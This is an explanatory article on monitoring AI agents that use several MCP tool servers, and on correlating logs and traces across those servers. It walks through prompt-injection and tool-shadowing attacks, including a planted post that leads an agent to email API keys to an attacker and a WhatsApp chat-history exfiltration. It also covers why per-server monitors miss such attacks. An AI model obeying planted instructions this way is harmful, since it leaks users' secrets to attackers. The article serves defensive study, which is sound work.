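# Cross-server security monitoring for AI agents that use many tools

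## What happens when an AI agent uses several tool servers, and who sees it?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model uses other software to work through a task. A one-sentence request from a user might lead it to search the web, open some files and send an email. Cross-server security monitoring means collecting records of those actions from all the tools and judging them together, because an attacker can divide an attack among the tools so that each tool's own records contain only ordinary requests. Security teams have compared records from ordinary computers in this way for decades, and agents are a recent addition to that work.

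Most agents connect to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Since December 2025 it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation. Before MCP, developers often wrote a separate connector for each pairing of application and tool, so ten applications and a hundred tools could need a thousand connectors. With MCP, each application and each tool needs to support the protocol only once, for a total of 110 implementations.

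The standard has spread quickly. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), the protocol's lead maintainers, count more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits (ready-made code for building on the protocol) in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from a little over 90 million in November 2025. They put total downloads since launch at 5 billion. Download counts don't measure users, since automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but other measures have also risen sharply. Tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), in its November 2026 update, counts 64,935 servers in the project's official registry, up from close to 2,000 a year earlier.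 Nobody knows how many of those servers get regular use.

### One request, two servers

MCP divides the work among a host, its clients and tool servers. The host is the application that the user has open, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It runs the agent and holds the model's context, which is all the text the model works from at a given moment. A tool server is a program that offers the agent functions such as reading files or sending email. A client is the part of the host that handles the connection to one tool server, so a host with five servers runs five clients. A tool call is one request from the agent to a tool server, including its arguments and result.

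Suppose a user types "summarise today's posts about a conference and email them to me" into a host with two tool servers, one for searching a social media platform and one for sending mail. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, use a search for conference posts as their example of a harmless task. With the email added, it runs like this:

1. The host connects to both servers, through one client each. Each server returns a list of its tools, giving for every tool a name, a description in ordinary prose and a schema of the inputs it accepts.
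2. The host puts the user's request into the model's context, together with both tool lists, and runs the model.
3. The model's output is a structured request for the tool `get_posts`, with the conference's name and today's date as arguments. The first client sends it to the posts server, which runs the search and returns, say, twenty posts.
4. The host adds the text of the twenty posts to the context and runs the model again.
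5. This time the output is a request for `send_mail`, with the user's own address as the recipient and a summary of the posts as the body. The second client sends it to the mail server, which delivers the message and returns a confirmation.
6. The host adds the confirmation to the context, runs the model a third time and displays its closing reply.

Very little of this reaches either server. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project included a sample tool call in the announcement of its July 2026 revision. The call sends a tool named "search" the single argument "otters", along with the protocol version and the name and version of the calling application. A server that requires users to sign in also receives an access token, which ties the call to an account. The request doesn't include what the user originally typed, which other servers the host has connected, or why the agent is searching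 for otters.

So the posts server handles one search, and the mail server handles one message from a user to themselves. The mail server's operators could not tell from their own records that the body of the message came from social media.

This isolation is deliberate. One design principle in the Model Context Protocol specification is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and that the full history stays with the host. This is right for privacy, since a social media company has no business knowing what its users email to themselves. But it also means that the host is the only one of these programs that handles both calls.

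### One context for every server

MCP keeps the servers apart, but the tool descriptions from both servers, the twenty posts and the mail server's confirmation all end up in the same context. A language model reads that context as one long sequence, and any part of it can affect what the model produces next. The agent needs this to do its job, because it can summarise the posts only if they are in the context when it writes the email. But a sentence inside one of those posts can change who receives the email just as easily as it can change the wording.

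Prompt injection means deliberately placing text in material the agent reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. In a March post on tool annotations (labels a server uses to describe how its tools behave), the Model Context Protocol project (2026) concedes that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has embedded in a web page, an email or a calendar event. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term in 2022, likewise attributes the problem to models acting on any sufficiently convincing text, whoever wrote it.

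Malicious instructions can reach an agent through tool results, which carry text from strangers, and through tool descriptions, which are easier to overlook. A host normally loads a server's whole list of tools at the start. The August 2026 Model Context Protocol roadmap identifies this as a problem because a server with a hundred tools adds a hundred descriptions to the context before the user has asked anything. Those descriptions can also steer the agent's calls to other servers, so a server can influence a session without receiving a single tool call, and its own record of tool calls stays empty. The maintainers plan to let a server offer a small entry point and reveal more of its tools as the conversation becomes more specific. That would reduce the amount of text from each server, but text from all the servers would still enter the same context.

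Zhao and colleagues blame the attacks they study more on the protocol than on the models. They say the root causes are that nothing isolates retrieved text from later tool calls and that MCP has no fine-grained way to limit what a tool may do once a chain of calls is under way.

This seems only partly fair to MCP, because an agent without MCP has the same shared context. The Model Context Protocol post makes this point about agents that can run commands on a computer without restriction. One injected instruction is enough to make such an agent leak data, whether the command tool came through MCP or the host's developers built it in. The maintainers say the protocol adds convenience. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the combination. A tool that searches a mailbox is fairly harmless when combined with a calculator, but much riskier when combined with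 a tool that can post to the web.

Agents can also use tools without MCP. Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, recalls that MCP became less appealing once it was clear that an agent with a terminal and `curl`, a small program for exchanging data with web addresses, could do most of what MCP did, and more flexibly. Willison has since come back to MCP, partly because its tools are easier to audit and control. This is a considerable advantage for monitoring. An MCP tool call has a name and labelled arguments, whereas a terminal command is free text that can start many other programs and contact any service on the internet, with no tool server in between to keep a record. An organisation whose agents work through terminals therefore has the same problem as one that uses MCP, but worse records for tackling it.

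### Who sees what

Besides the host and the servers, three other parties may see the agent's work. Many organisations route their agents' tool calls through a gateway, an intermediary that can check, block or record them. The model provider is the company that runs the language model, often on its own computers rather than the user's. A sizeable organisation also has a security team, whose job is to notice when something has gone wrong. The table shows what each of them can normally observe. A session here is one continuous piece of work by an agent, usually one conversation or task.

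| Party | What it can observe | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host | The user's request, the model's output and every tool call in its own sessions, with arguments and results | Sessions on other hosts; what a server does internally with a call |
| Tool server | Calls to its own tools, from many clients and often from many organisations | The user's request, the conversation and all calls to other servers |
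| Gateway | The calls that pass through it, from several hosts to several servers | Calls that take another route, such as those to a server on the user's own laptop; tools built into the host; the conversation |
| Model provider | The context that hosts send to its models: requests, tool descriptions, tool results and the calls that the model asks for | Sessions that use another company's model; whether the host carried out a call, except as the returned result shows it |
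| Security team | Whatever records the other parties pass on, besides its usual records from laptops, networks and accounts | Anything that nobody recorded or passed on |

The host and the tool server have almost opposite views of an agent's activity. Resend, a company that sends email for other software, handled more than a million MCP calls in a month this summer, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Its staff could notice the same odd recipient address in fifty unrelated accounts, which no single customer's host could do. But Resend can't know what an agent read just before making a call. The customer's host has that information, though only for its own sessions.

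Companies can occupy more than one row. OpenAI runs both ChatGPT, which is a host, and the models behind it, and Anthropic does the same with Claude. Anthropic also shares a little of what it sees with developers who have a server in Claude's public directory. Its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a dashboard that shows them their server's adoption, errors and response times, with usage broken down by product. These figures help developers fix a slow server, but they would not reveal an attack that depends on what another server returned. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no outside model provider, and nobody outside the organisation holds a copy of the context. Where there is an outside provider, the contract determines what it may keep or inspect.

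What a gateway's operators can learn depends on how much of each request the gateway reads. The July 2026 revision puts the tool's name in the header of the web request, so a gateway can sort and authorise calls without reading the rest. A gateway that reads only the header can record that an agent used `send_mail` at 09:14, but not who received the message. People in the field distinguish between metadata (which tool was called, when, and on whose behalf) and content (the arguments and results).

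The security team has the strongest reason to monitor an agent's tool use but sees the least of it. It receives nothing automatically from the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The MCP documentation suggests that applications can keep activity logs of all tool executions and their results, but this is optional, and a log that stays on an employee's laptop is of little help to a team somewhere else.

### Logs, traces and correlation

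A log is a timestamped list of events that a program writes as it runs, such as "09:14:02, account 311 searched for posts". Telemetry is the broader term for records that running software sends out about what it does, including both events and measurements such as response times. A central log is a single store that receives records from several hosts, gateways or tool servers.

A trace is more specific, consisting of the records of all the operations that one request set off, linked by a shared identifier. The conference request above set off three runs of the model and two tool calls. If all five records carry the same identifier, anyone with access to them can reconstruct the whole sequence. If they don't, an analyst has to match them by account, machine and time, and may mix in unrelated activity that happened at the same time.

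Security teams already match records of the same activity from different sources and judge them together, which is called correlation. Suppose a company's sign-in server records that an employee's account logged in at two in the morning from an unfamiliar address. Four minutes later, the file server records the same account opening several thousand documents. Then the network equipment records a large upload from the same machine to a storage site the company does not use. Any one of these entries would probably go unnoticed, because employees travel, some of them open many files, and large uploads happen every day. Together, they suggest that someone is using a stolen password. Large organisations buy security information and event management software, which gathers the logs, converts them to a common format and raises an alert when a combination of entries fits a rule.

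The same software can also take in records of tool calls, which is enough for some purposes. It could pair the search at 09:14:02 with the email at 09:14:09 and show that one account was behind both. The stolen-password case stood out because of the hour, the address and the destination, all of which are metadata. But an agent following an injected instruction uses the right account, on the right machine, in the middle of the working day, and the user may well have asked for an email. Telling whether the recipient's address came from the user or from a stranger's post requires the agent's context, which the mail server never receives.

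## How does an attack spread across servers while each one looks normal?

The mail server in the conference example had no information about whether the user or a stranger had chosen the recipient. Attackers can exploit this by planting instructions in material the agent will read, causing it to steal data using only legitimate tools. They can also run their own tool server, with descriptions that change how the agent uses someone else's server. Both are cross-server attacks, in which the harm comes from the combination of actions on two or more servers.

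### Planted text and three honest tools

Zhao and colleagues work through an attack that starts from the same search for conference posts. The user's host has three tool servers: one for a social media platform, one for files on the laptop and one for email. The attacker publishes a post that mentions the conference, so that the search will find it, and adds a few sentences addressed to any AI assistant that reads it. These sentences pass the theft off as a routine diagnostic job. The attack then has three stages:

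1. The user asks for the latest posts about the conference. The agent calls the posts server, and the attacker's post enters the model's context with all the others.
2. Following the planted instructions, the model requests a settings file from the file server. The file contains API keys, the passwords that programs use to sign in to other services.
3. The model requests an email to the attacker's address with the contents of the file as its body, and the mail server sends it.

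The host then displays the posts, as the user asked. If the host runs tool calls without asking for approval, the user has no reason to suspect anything.

During the attack, every server does what its developers built it to do. The attacker needs only a place to publish text that the agent will find and an address to receive the data. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot break into the host, the model or any of the servers, cannot intercept their traffic and does not know what files the user has.

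The three servers might log the episode as follows. The times and the neighbouring entries are invented.

Posts server:

```
09:13:51  account 874  get_posts  "train strike"   20 posts
09:14:02  account 311  get_posts  "IEEE S&P"       20 posts
09:14:03  account 529  get_posts  "flat to rent"   12 posts
```

File server, on the user's laptop:

```
08:47:30  read_file  meeting-notes.md    6 KB
09:14:06  read_file  mcp.json            2 KB
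09:40:12  read_file  budget.csv         31 KB
```

Mail server:

```
09:14:07  account 662  send_mail  1 recipient   4 KB
09:14:09  account 311  send_mail  1 recipient   2 KB
09:14:11  account 158  send_mail  3 recipients  9 KB
```

The middle line of each log is part of the attack. The user did ask for the search, agents often read settings files, particularly in programming work, and 2 KB is an ordinary size for an email. Someone with all three logs might notice that the file and the email are the same size and were logged three seconds apart, but two of the logs belong to different companies and the third is on a laptop.

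An attack can need as few as two servers. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Snyk Labs, a security research group. An agent fetches a web page that contains hidden instructions, reads a local file through a second server, and then sends the file out through the first server, since a tool that requests web pages can also transmit data. Checking either server alone would miss this. The attack would have been prevented by a rule that text from the web must never authorise the agent to read a local file and send it out. Zheng and colleagues point out that no component is responsible for enforcing this rule: one server handles network access, the other converts files, the host chooses tools, and the user interface handles consent. They also modelled five agent protocols formally, including MCP, and found 30 failures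 that appear only when systems are combined. None of the protocols assigns responsibility for preventing such failures.

### A description that changes another server's tool

In its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), the agent security company Invariant Labs gave the name "tool shadowing" to attacks in which one server's tool descriptions change how the agent uses another server's tools. The company connected Cursor to a trusted email server and to a malicious server with a tool for adding two numbers. The adding tool's description contained a false claim that, for technical reasons, the email tool had to send all mail to an address that belonged to the attacker. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address. The new recipient appeared in the arguments of the tool call, but the agent did not mention the change anywhere else.

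Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published a week later, applied the same technique to private messages. The malicious server ran alongside a trusted WhatsApp server and offered a "fact of the day" tool. The tool's description was harmless when the user installed and approved it. On its second launch, the server supplied a different description with instructions for the model to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and attach the user's chat history. The hosts didn't notify users when a description changed.

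The chat history then left through the trusted server as an ordinary WhatsApp message. WhatsApp's encryption didn't protect it, because the attacker was the recipient. Running the malicious server in a sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach) wouldn't have helped either, because that server never handled the stolen messages.

Cursor did ask the user to approve the message, but the dialog showed the recipient only as a phone number, and the text looked like a one-word greeting. The chat history was out of view unless the user scrolled far to the right.

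In this attack, the WhatsApp server's log would contain a request to list chats and a message to one number. The malicious server's log would contain two requests for its list of tools and no tool calls. A central log that collects only tool calls would therefore record the theft but not its cause. To find the cause, an investigator would need a copy of the tool descriptions that were in the model's context at the time.

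Invariant Labs later added an experiment with no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent leaked the user's contacts. This attack was harder to carry out than the one through a tool description, perhaps because models give less weight to instructions in tool results. It is also easier to monitor, because the WhatsApp server's own log covers the whole sequence, from delivering the attacker's message to sending out the contacts.

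### How common are the parts?

The three-stage attack needs a tool that brings in outside text, a tool that reads private data and a tool that sends data out. Few servers offer all three, according to a census by Zhao and colleagues. They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two public directories and a list on GitHub, including only servers that a user can start with a single command.

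For the census, a language model read the description and input schema of every tool and judged which of the three capabilities it had, and three human reviewers checked the results. This step flagged 5,666 tools as potentially risky. The team then ran those tools in a real host, using fake secrets and specially prepared inputs where possible, to check whether each one did what its description suggested. They confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of all the tools in the census.

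The true figure is probably higher, because the team counted any tool it could not run as unconfirmed, even if the tool works for its usual users. The team could not register for about 30% of the servers, some of which required a credit card or a company account. Others depended on complicated software or kept crashing.

Of the confirmed tools, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only 19 had more than one of these capabilities, and only two had all three. One of those two runs any command it receives, so it is suitable for every stage of an attack. Of the servers, 370 (27.2%) offered at least one confirmed tool, but only two had all three capabilities. An attacker will therefore usually need more than one server.

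These numbers allow more than 37 million combinations of one tool of each kind, too many to vet one by one. Labelling each tool with its capabilities is much more practical, and an analyst can then look for sessions that use all three. The census doesn't show how many users have connected such a combination, and with 1,360 servers it covers a small part of today's registry.

### How often do the attacks work?

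Zhao and colleagues also built ten complete chains from the confirmed tools, favouring popular servers, and ran each chain ten times in Cursor with automatic approval on. Nine chains combined different servers, and the tenth used three tools from a single Microsoft 365 server. Data leaked in 36 of the 100 runs. They emphasise a more generous count, that nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once.

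The most reliable chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email through Gmail, leaked data in eight of ten runs. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a project planner and a tool for creating folders in a record collection. The team attributes the failure to how loosely related these tools are.

They then tried the web, file and Gmail chain in five hosts, with six named models and three wordings of the planted text. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the file in 53 of 75 attempts and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60. Every host leaked data with at least one model, but each model behaved much the same across hosts, so the choice of model mattered more than the host.

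GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model from the same company as GPT-5, fell for 33.3% of the attacks in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, so GPT-5's perfect record does not mean that newer models have solved the problem. The benchmark hides malicious instructions in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and bases them on attacks that PromptArmor's staff have found in real systems. Its results are not directly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues, because the tasks and attacks differ. Still, GPT-5's record is probably partly due to the fairly simple wording of the attacks it faced.

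The newest models do better, but their results vary widely. In November 2026, attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2, 50.0% against Kimi K3.1 Pro and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. These figures come from PromptArmor, a security vendor with an interest in reporting high rates, and cover ransomware as well as data theft. Even a low rate matters when many agents read the same text. If the 2.4% rate held for a public post, an attacker could expect to hijack about 24 of every 1,000 agents that read it.

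Hosts have changed too, and many users now let them act without approval. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage figures in which about 20% of new users turn on full automatic approval, and over 40% of experienced users do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" that runs tools without asking. The mode has been the default since mid-August 2026, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

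Anthropic first had the evaluator Trajectory Labs test auto mode. Willison quotes its finding that none of 720 injection attempts against three Claude models succeeded. Willison (2026) reported that by late August the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. The 720 attempts covered 72 scenarios, and attackers can try others.

An organisation could avoid much of this by blocking data flow between servers. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) measured how this affects attack success and task completion, using 2024 models and setups in which the attacker controlled one server. With no restrictions, cross-server attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time and agents completed 94.2% of their tasks. Blocking all flow between servers reduced attack success to 8.7% and task completion to 61.8%. When the user was asked to approve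 each transfer, 31.7% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 87.4% of their tasks.

Under a full block, even the harmless conference request would fail. Adding servers also raised the attack success rate, from 47.8% when the compromised server was the only one to 78.3% when there were five. The exact percentages probably don't hold for current models, but the trade-off remains. An organisation that wants its agents to combine tools will need a way to notice when a combination goes wrong.

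### Why separate counts are not enough

Even excellent monitoring of each server can miss such a combination, as a small example shows. Suppose an organisation's agents run 100 sessions in a morning, using a file server and a mail server. No session reads private data more than once or sends more than one message to an outside address. Here are two ways the morning could have gone:

| | World one | World two |
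| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions that only read private data | 50 | 0 |
| Sessions that only send a message out | 50 | 0 |
| Sessions that do both | 0 | 50 |
| Sessions that do neither | 0 | 50 |
| **Reads in the file server's log** | **50** | **50** |
| **Messages in the mail server's log** | **50** | **50** |

Suppose the file server logs 50 reads and the mail server logs 50 messages. The counts would be the same whether 50 sessions could have read a private file and emailed it to a stranger or none could have. If the security team sets an alarm on either count, it will go off in both cases or in neither.

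Copying both logs to one place distinguishes the two worlds if every entry carries a session identifier. World one then has 100 identifiers that each appear once, and world two has 50 that each appear twice. Without identifiers, the combined log has 50 reads and 50 messages in both worlds, and nothing links a read to a message.

If, out of *n* sessions, *a* read private data and *b* send a message out, the number that do both is at least *a* + *b* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. With 100 sessions, counts of 50 and 50 allow any overlap from 0 to 50, while counts of 60 and 70 mean that at least 30 sessions did both. Separate counts can therefore sometimes reveal an overlap, but sessions that read private data or write to outsiders are often a small minority. The minimum is then zero, so it remains possible that no session did both.

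The example assumes that nothing else in the logs links a read to a message, for instance because all the agents share one service account. It also assumes that timing doesn't help, which depends on how busy the system is. Consider an agent that sends its message within five seconds of reading the file. If the organisation's agents together send one message a minute, an unrelated message will follow a read that closely only about one time in twelve, so a close match is some evidence of a link. If they send one message a second, an unrelated message will follow nearly every read within five seconds.

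The other assumption is that the content doesn't help either, perhaps because the logs contain only metadata. If both servers kept full copies of what they handled, an analyst could search the emails for text from the files. That would work here without session identifiers, but the organisation would have to store a great deal of private data.

Better software at each server cannot solve this problem. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a limit on any detector that judges one record (a message or tool call) at a time. The share of malicious records it catches, minus the share of harmless records it wrongly flags, cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two kinds of record, a statistical measure of how different they look to the detector. If they look identical, the distance is zero and the detector flags harmless records as often as malicious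 ones.

Matching by session reduces the number of sessions worth investigating from 100 to 50, but it cannot separate theft from ordinary work. All 50 sessions in world two may be legitimate, because people do ask agents to email files to customers. Matching would also miss an attack that read the data in one session and sent it out in another, or that used many accounts.

The host can already distinguish the two cases in its own sessions because it makes both calls. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) reviewed existing defences for MCP and described the host as a uniquely effective place for checks. They found that most defences focus on individual tools, with persistent gaps at the host.

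### What a single server can catch

The limit that Hu and Wang prove applies only when malicious records look like harmless ones, and often they don't. In their experiments, detectors that judged each piece of a split attack separately still caught the attacks that contained visible clues. Checks on one server are also simpler than joint monitoring, and they can block a call before it does harm.

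An attack is easiest to stop when it sends data to a forbidden recipient. If a company allows its agents to email only colleagues, the mail server can enforce the rule without any record of what the agent has read. This would have stopped the theft of the settings file, and a list of permitted phone numbers would have stopped the WhatsApp demonstration. The rule suits an agent that writes internal reports, but not one that answers customers. It is also harder to apply to shared workspaces. Some of the chains that Zhao and colleagues tested sent data out through Slack, Notion or a project tracker, which many companies' agents use every day for legitimate work.

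The file server could have prevented the same theft by blocking access to the settings file, since few agents need to read their own passwords. But an agent that prepares the payroll does need the salary table, and the file server cannot detect where the agent will send the salaries next.

A server can also recognise some secrets on their way out. For example, a mail server can search outgoing messages for API keys, which often have a fixed format. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, recommend that hosts also check outgoing content for sensitive data. However, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warn that agents can often get data past a company's network filters because those filters don't inspect MCP messages. Even a filter that inspects everything is less likely to catch a secret that the agent has encoded or a credential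 hidden in a DNS record (an entry in the internet's address system). Most private information, such as a chat history, is also hard to detect because it has no special format to distinguish it from other text.

A changed tool description is easier to detect, because the host only has to compare the new text with the old. Invariant Labs recommends that hosts store a hash of each approved description. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it is practically certain to change if the text does. If the hash no longer matches, the host can refuse to load the tool. This check would have exposed the fact-of-the-day server on its second launch, without any records from the WhatsApp server. Gateways can run the same check for a whole organisation, and *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports that Microsoft's guidance for its Azure cloud service recommends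 something similar. Hashes can't reveal that a description was malicious from the start, and because honest developers also revise their descriptions, somebody has to read the changes.

### Scanning servers before use

Another option is to inspect a server before connecting an agent to it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested two open-source scanners on 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve types of attack. They used a program to assemble the servers from ready-made parts.

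The first scanner, Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, looks for suspicious patterns in tool descriptions and in how data could flow between tools. It caught only four of the 120, but most of the twelve attack types involve parts of a server that it wasn't designed to examine. All four had malicious tool descriptions.

The second scanner, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, uses a language model to read a server's code and settings. It did better, though very unevenly:

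| Where the malicious part was | Caught, out of ten |
| --- | --- |
| Code that runs when the server starts | 10 |
| Launch settings | 8 |
| Code inside a tool | 7 |
| Tool descriptions | 4 |
| Tool results | 2 |
| The server's name and description | 0 |

AI-Infra-Guard was good at finding malicious code but poor at finding misleading prose, which tool shadowing depends on entirely. The scanner used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a current model might well do better. The high scores for code also deserve some caution, because the ten servers in that row drew on a stock of only seven pieces of malicious start-up code and so can't represent ten independent tests.

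Both scanners had practical drawbacks. AI-Infra-Guard took about ten minutes and $0.50 per server, and its results varied between runs. mcp-scan had to launch a server to scan it, so any malicious start-up code ran before the scan finished.

The test measured how well scanners inspect servers before use, which is different from monitoring them during use. *MCPShield* (2026), a proposal for agents that adjust their trust in a server over time, describes servers that behave well in early interactions and cause harm later. The WhatsApp demonstration worked this way. A scan at installation would have found a harmless tool that returned a fact about computer viruses.

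Even a perfect scanner would miss the three-stage attack, because the posts, file and mail servers are not malicious. The malicious part is a social media post, which the attacker can publish long after the scan.

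## What must be recorded, and how are the records joined?

The theft that began with the conference search left one line in each of three logs, with little to connect them. To catch such a theft, an organisation needs to record more detail about each tool call and pass an identifier along with the calls, so that it can join records from different servers.

### The fields of a joint record

The table lists what the record of one tool call should contain. The last column gives invented values for the email used to steal the settings file.

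| Field | What it is for | Value in the theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | Shows whose authority the agent used | Account 311 |
| Agent | Separates the agent's actions from the user's own, and one agent's from another's | Desktop assistant, laptop 12 |
| Session | Groups the calls of one conversation | s-5521 |
| Task | Ties calls to a piece of business, such as a support ticket, that may outlast a session | None |
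| Server and tool | Lets an analyst label the call as bringing in text, reading private data or sending data out | Mail server, `send_mail` |
| Version of the tool description | Identifies the text that was in the model's context | Hash of the approved description |
| Arguments | Show which file, which recipient, which message | Attacker's address, 2 KB body |
| Result | Shows what entered the context, and whether the tool ran at all | Delivered |
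| Time | Puts the calls in order | 09:14:09 |
| Policy decision | Shows which check allowed or refused the call | Allowed, automatic approval |

Each record needs separate fields for the user and the agent because the two often share an account, or many agents share one. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a consumer-credit business whose agents ran under general service accounts with far more permissions than any single job needed. A record that contains only the account name doesn't show which agent made a call, or for whom.

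Each MCP request has a place for the client's name and version, but this is weak evidence of identity. The current specification's *Overview* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) warns that these details are self-reported and not verified by the protocol, and that developers shouldn't rely on them for security decisions. An access token is better evidence, though it identifies an account rather than an agent. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version of the protocol in which every operation would carry details of identity, delegation and risk.

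The version of the tool description matters because of attacks like the WhatsApp one. A hash is enough to identify the version if somebody keeps a copy of the text behind each hash. Only the host's records can show which version a session used. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the July 2026 revision lets clients reuse a tool list for a period that the server sets, and lets a gateway keep a copy if the server marks the list as public. A server's log might therefore show that the server sent its list at 8 a.m., but not which sessions still had that list in context at noon.

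The result field has to distinguish a tool that failed from a tool that never ran. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) presents an open-source recorder that separates four outcomes: the tool worked, the tool ran and reported an error, the server rejected the request before running anything, or the server crashed partway through. The recorder treats a crashed call as one that ran, which is the safe assumption for an investigator because a mail server can send a message and then crash before confirming it. Guda and colleagues handle the same problem by writing one entry before each call and another after it, so a call that never returned has only the first entry.

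*Observability in Agentic Networking* proposes the most detailed scheme for recording the policy decision. It comes from Kube Agentic Networking, a project within Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to run programs across large numbers of machines. The scheme has one field for whether the gateway allowed or denied the call and another for whether the check itself worked. When a gateway correctly blocks an agent from deleting customer data, the record shows a denial and a successful check. A third field identifies the rule that decided the outcome, or the default refusal if no rule permitted the call. Without these fields, an analyst who finds a failed `send_mail` can't tell whether the gateway blocked a theft or the mail server had a fault.

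### An identifier that travels with the call

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, publishes a format for passing a trace's identifier from one program to the next. The format, Trace Context, centres on a line of text named `traceparent`. In the theft, the request to read the settings file might have carried this one:

```
00-3f9c2a7be1d04856a0c7f2915e6b8d44-c41e07d29b5f6a83-01
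```

It has four parts, with a hyphen between them:

- `00` is the version of the format.
- The next 32 characters are the trace ID. Every record of the same trace has the same one. It is long enough that programs can choose it at random without any realistic chance of a clash.
- The next 16 characters identify the operation that made this call. The record of one operation, with its start and end, is a span, so this is the caller's span ID.
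- `01` means that the caller is recording the trace. With `00`, it may not be.

Engineers who use traces to find slow or broken software often keep only a small random sample, because one slow request looks much like the next. A security team that kept a random 1% of traces would have records of only about 1% of the attacks.

The client puts the line in `_meta`, a compartment of the MCP request for information about the request itself. Leaving out the two fields that every request must have there, the call looks like this:

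```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "arguments": { "path": "mcp.json" },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-3f9c2a7be1d04856a0c7f2915e6b8d44-c41e07d29b5f6a83-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The file server reads the line and opens its own span. It copies the trace ID, generates a new span ID and records the client's span as the parent. If it then calls another service, it sends a new `traceparent` with the same trace ID and its own span ID in the third position, and that service repeats these steps.

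The model produces only the tool's name and arguments, and the client's ordinary code then adds the identifier, so a planted instruction can't make the model leave it out.

### One trace through three servers

If the host and all three servers support trace context and send their records to one central log, the theft produces the spans below, all with the trace ID `3f9c…`. The table shows only the first four characters of each span ID and omits the host's spans for model runs.

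| Time | Recorded by | Operation | Span | Parent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:14:01 | Host | Handle the user's request | `10aa` | None |
| 09:14:02 | Host | Call `get_posts` | `21b7` | `10aa` |
| 09:14:02 | Posts server | Run `get_posts` | `5e03` | `21b7` |
| 09:14:06 | Host | Call `read_file` | `c41e` | `10aa` |
| 09:14:06 | File server | Run `read_file` | `77d2` | `c41e` |
| 09:14:09 | Host | Call `send_mail` | `e90f` | `10aa` |
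| 09:14:09 | Mail server | Run `send_mail` | `1b6c` | `e90f` |
| 09:14:09 | Mail server | Pass the message to a delivery service | `8f34` | `1b6c` |

An analyst can follow the email back through its parents, from `1b6c` to `e90f` to `10aa`, the user's request. Every other span with the same trace ID also belongs to that request. The analyst can therefore see that a search for conference posts led to a read of a settings file and an outgoing email, without any other account's traffic mixed in.

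With the links, the servers' clocks don't have to agree either. If the laptop's clock were five seconds fast, matching by time would put the file read after the email. The trace gives the right order because the host's own spans for the two calls come from one clock.

No server's span is the parent of another server's span, because the servers never contacted each other. The trace shows that the agent read the file and then sent an email while working on the same request, but not whether the email contained the file's contents. Finding that out requires the content of the calls or some way to follow data through the model.

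A trace covers one request, whereas a session can include dozens. If the agent read the planted post while answering the user's first message and sent the email while answering the fourth, the two calls would normally have different trace IDs, so the joint record also needs a session identifier. W3C has a companion format for such information called Baggage, a list of names and values that each program passes to the next. The Kubernetes proposal uses it for user and agent identifiers, and a host could add the session and the task in the same way.

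Baggage reaches every server in the chain, including those of outside companies, so the proposal allows the user's identifier to be disguised. Baggage is also only text that the sender writes, and neither format has a signature. An organisation can therefore trust these values from its own hosts and gateways, but not from a stranger's software.

### What changed in July 2026

Until July 2026, MCP had a header, `Mcp-Session-Id`, that seemed suited to joining records. According to the Model Context Protocol project's announcement of the release candidate, the server replied to the client's opening message with a session identifier, which the client had to repeat on every later request. This tied the client to the copy of the server that had issued the identifier.

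A host with three servers could therefore have three unrelated session identifiers. Because each identifier covered only one server, adding them would not have linked the theft's entries across the three logs.

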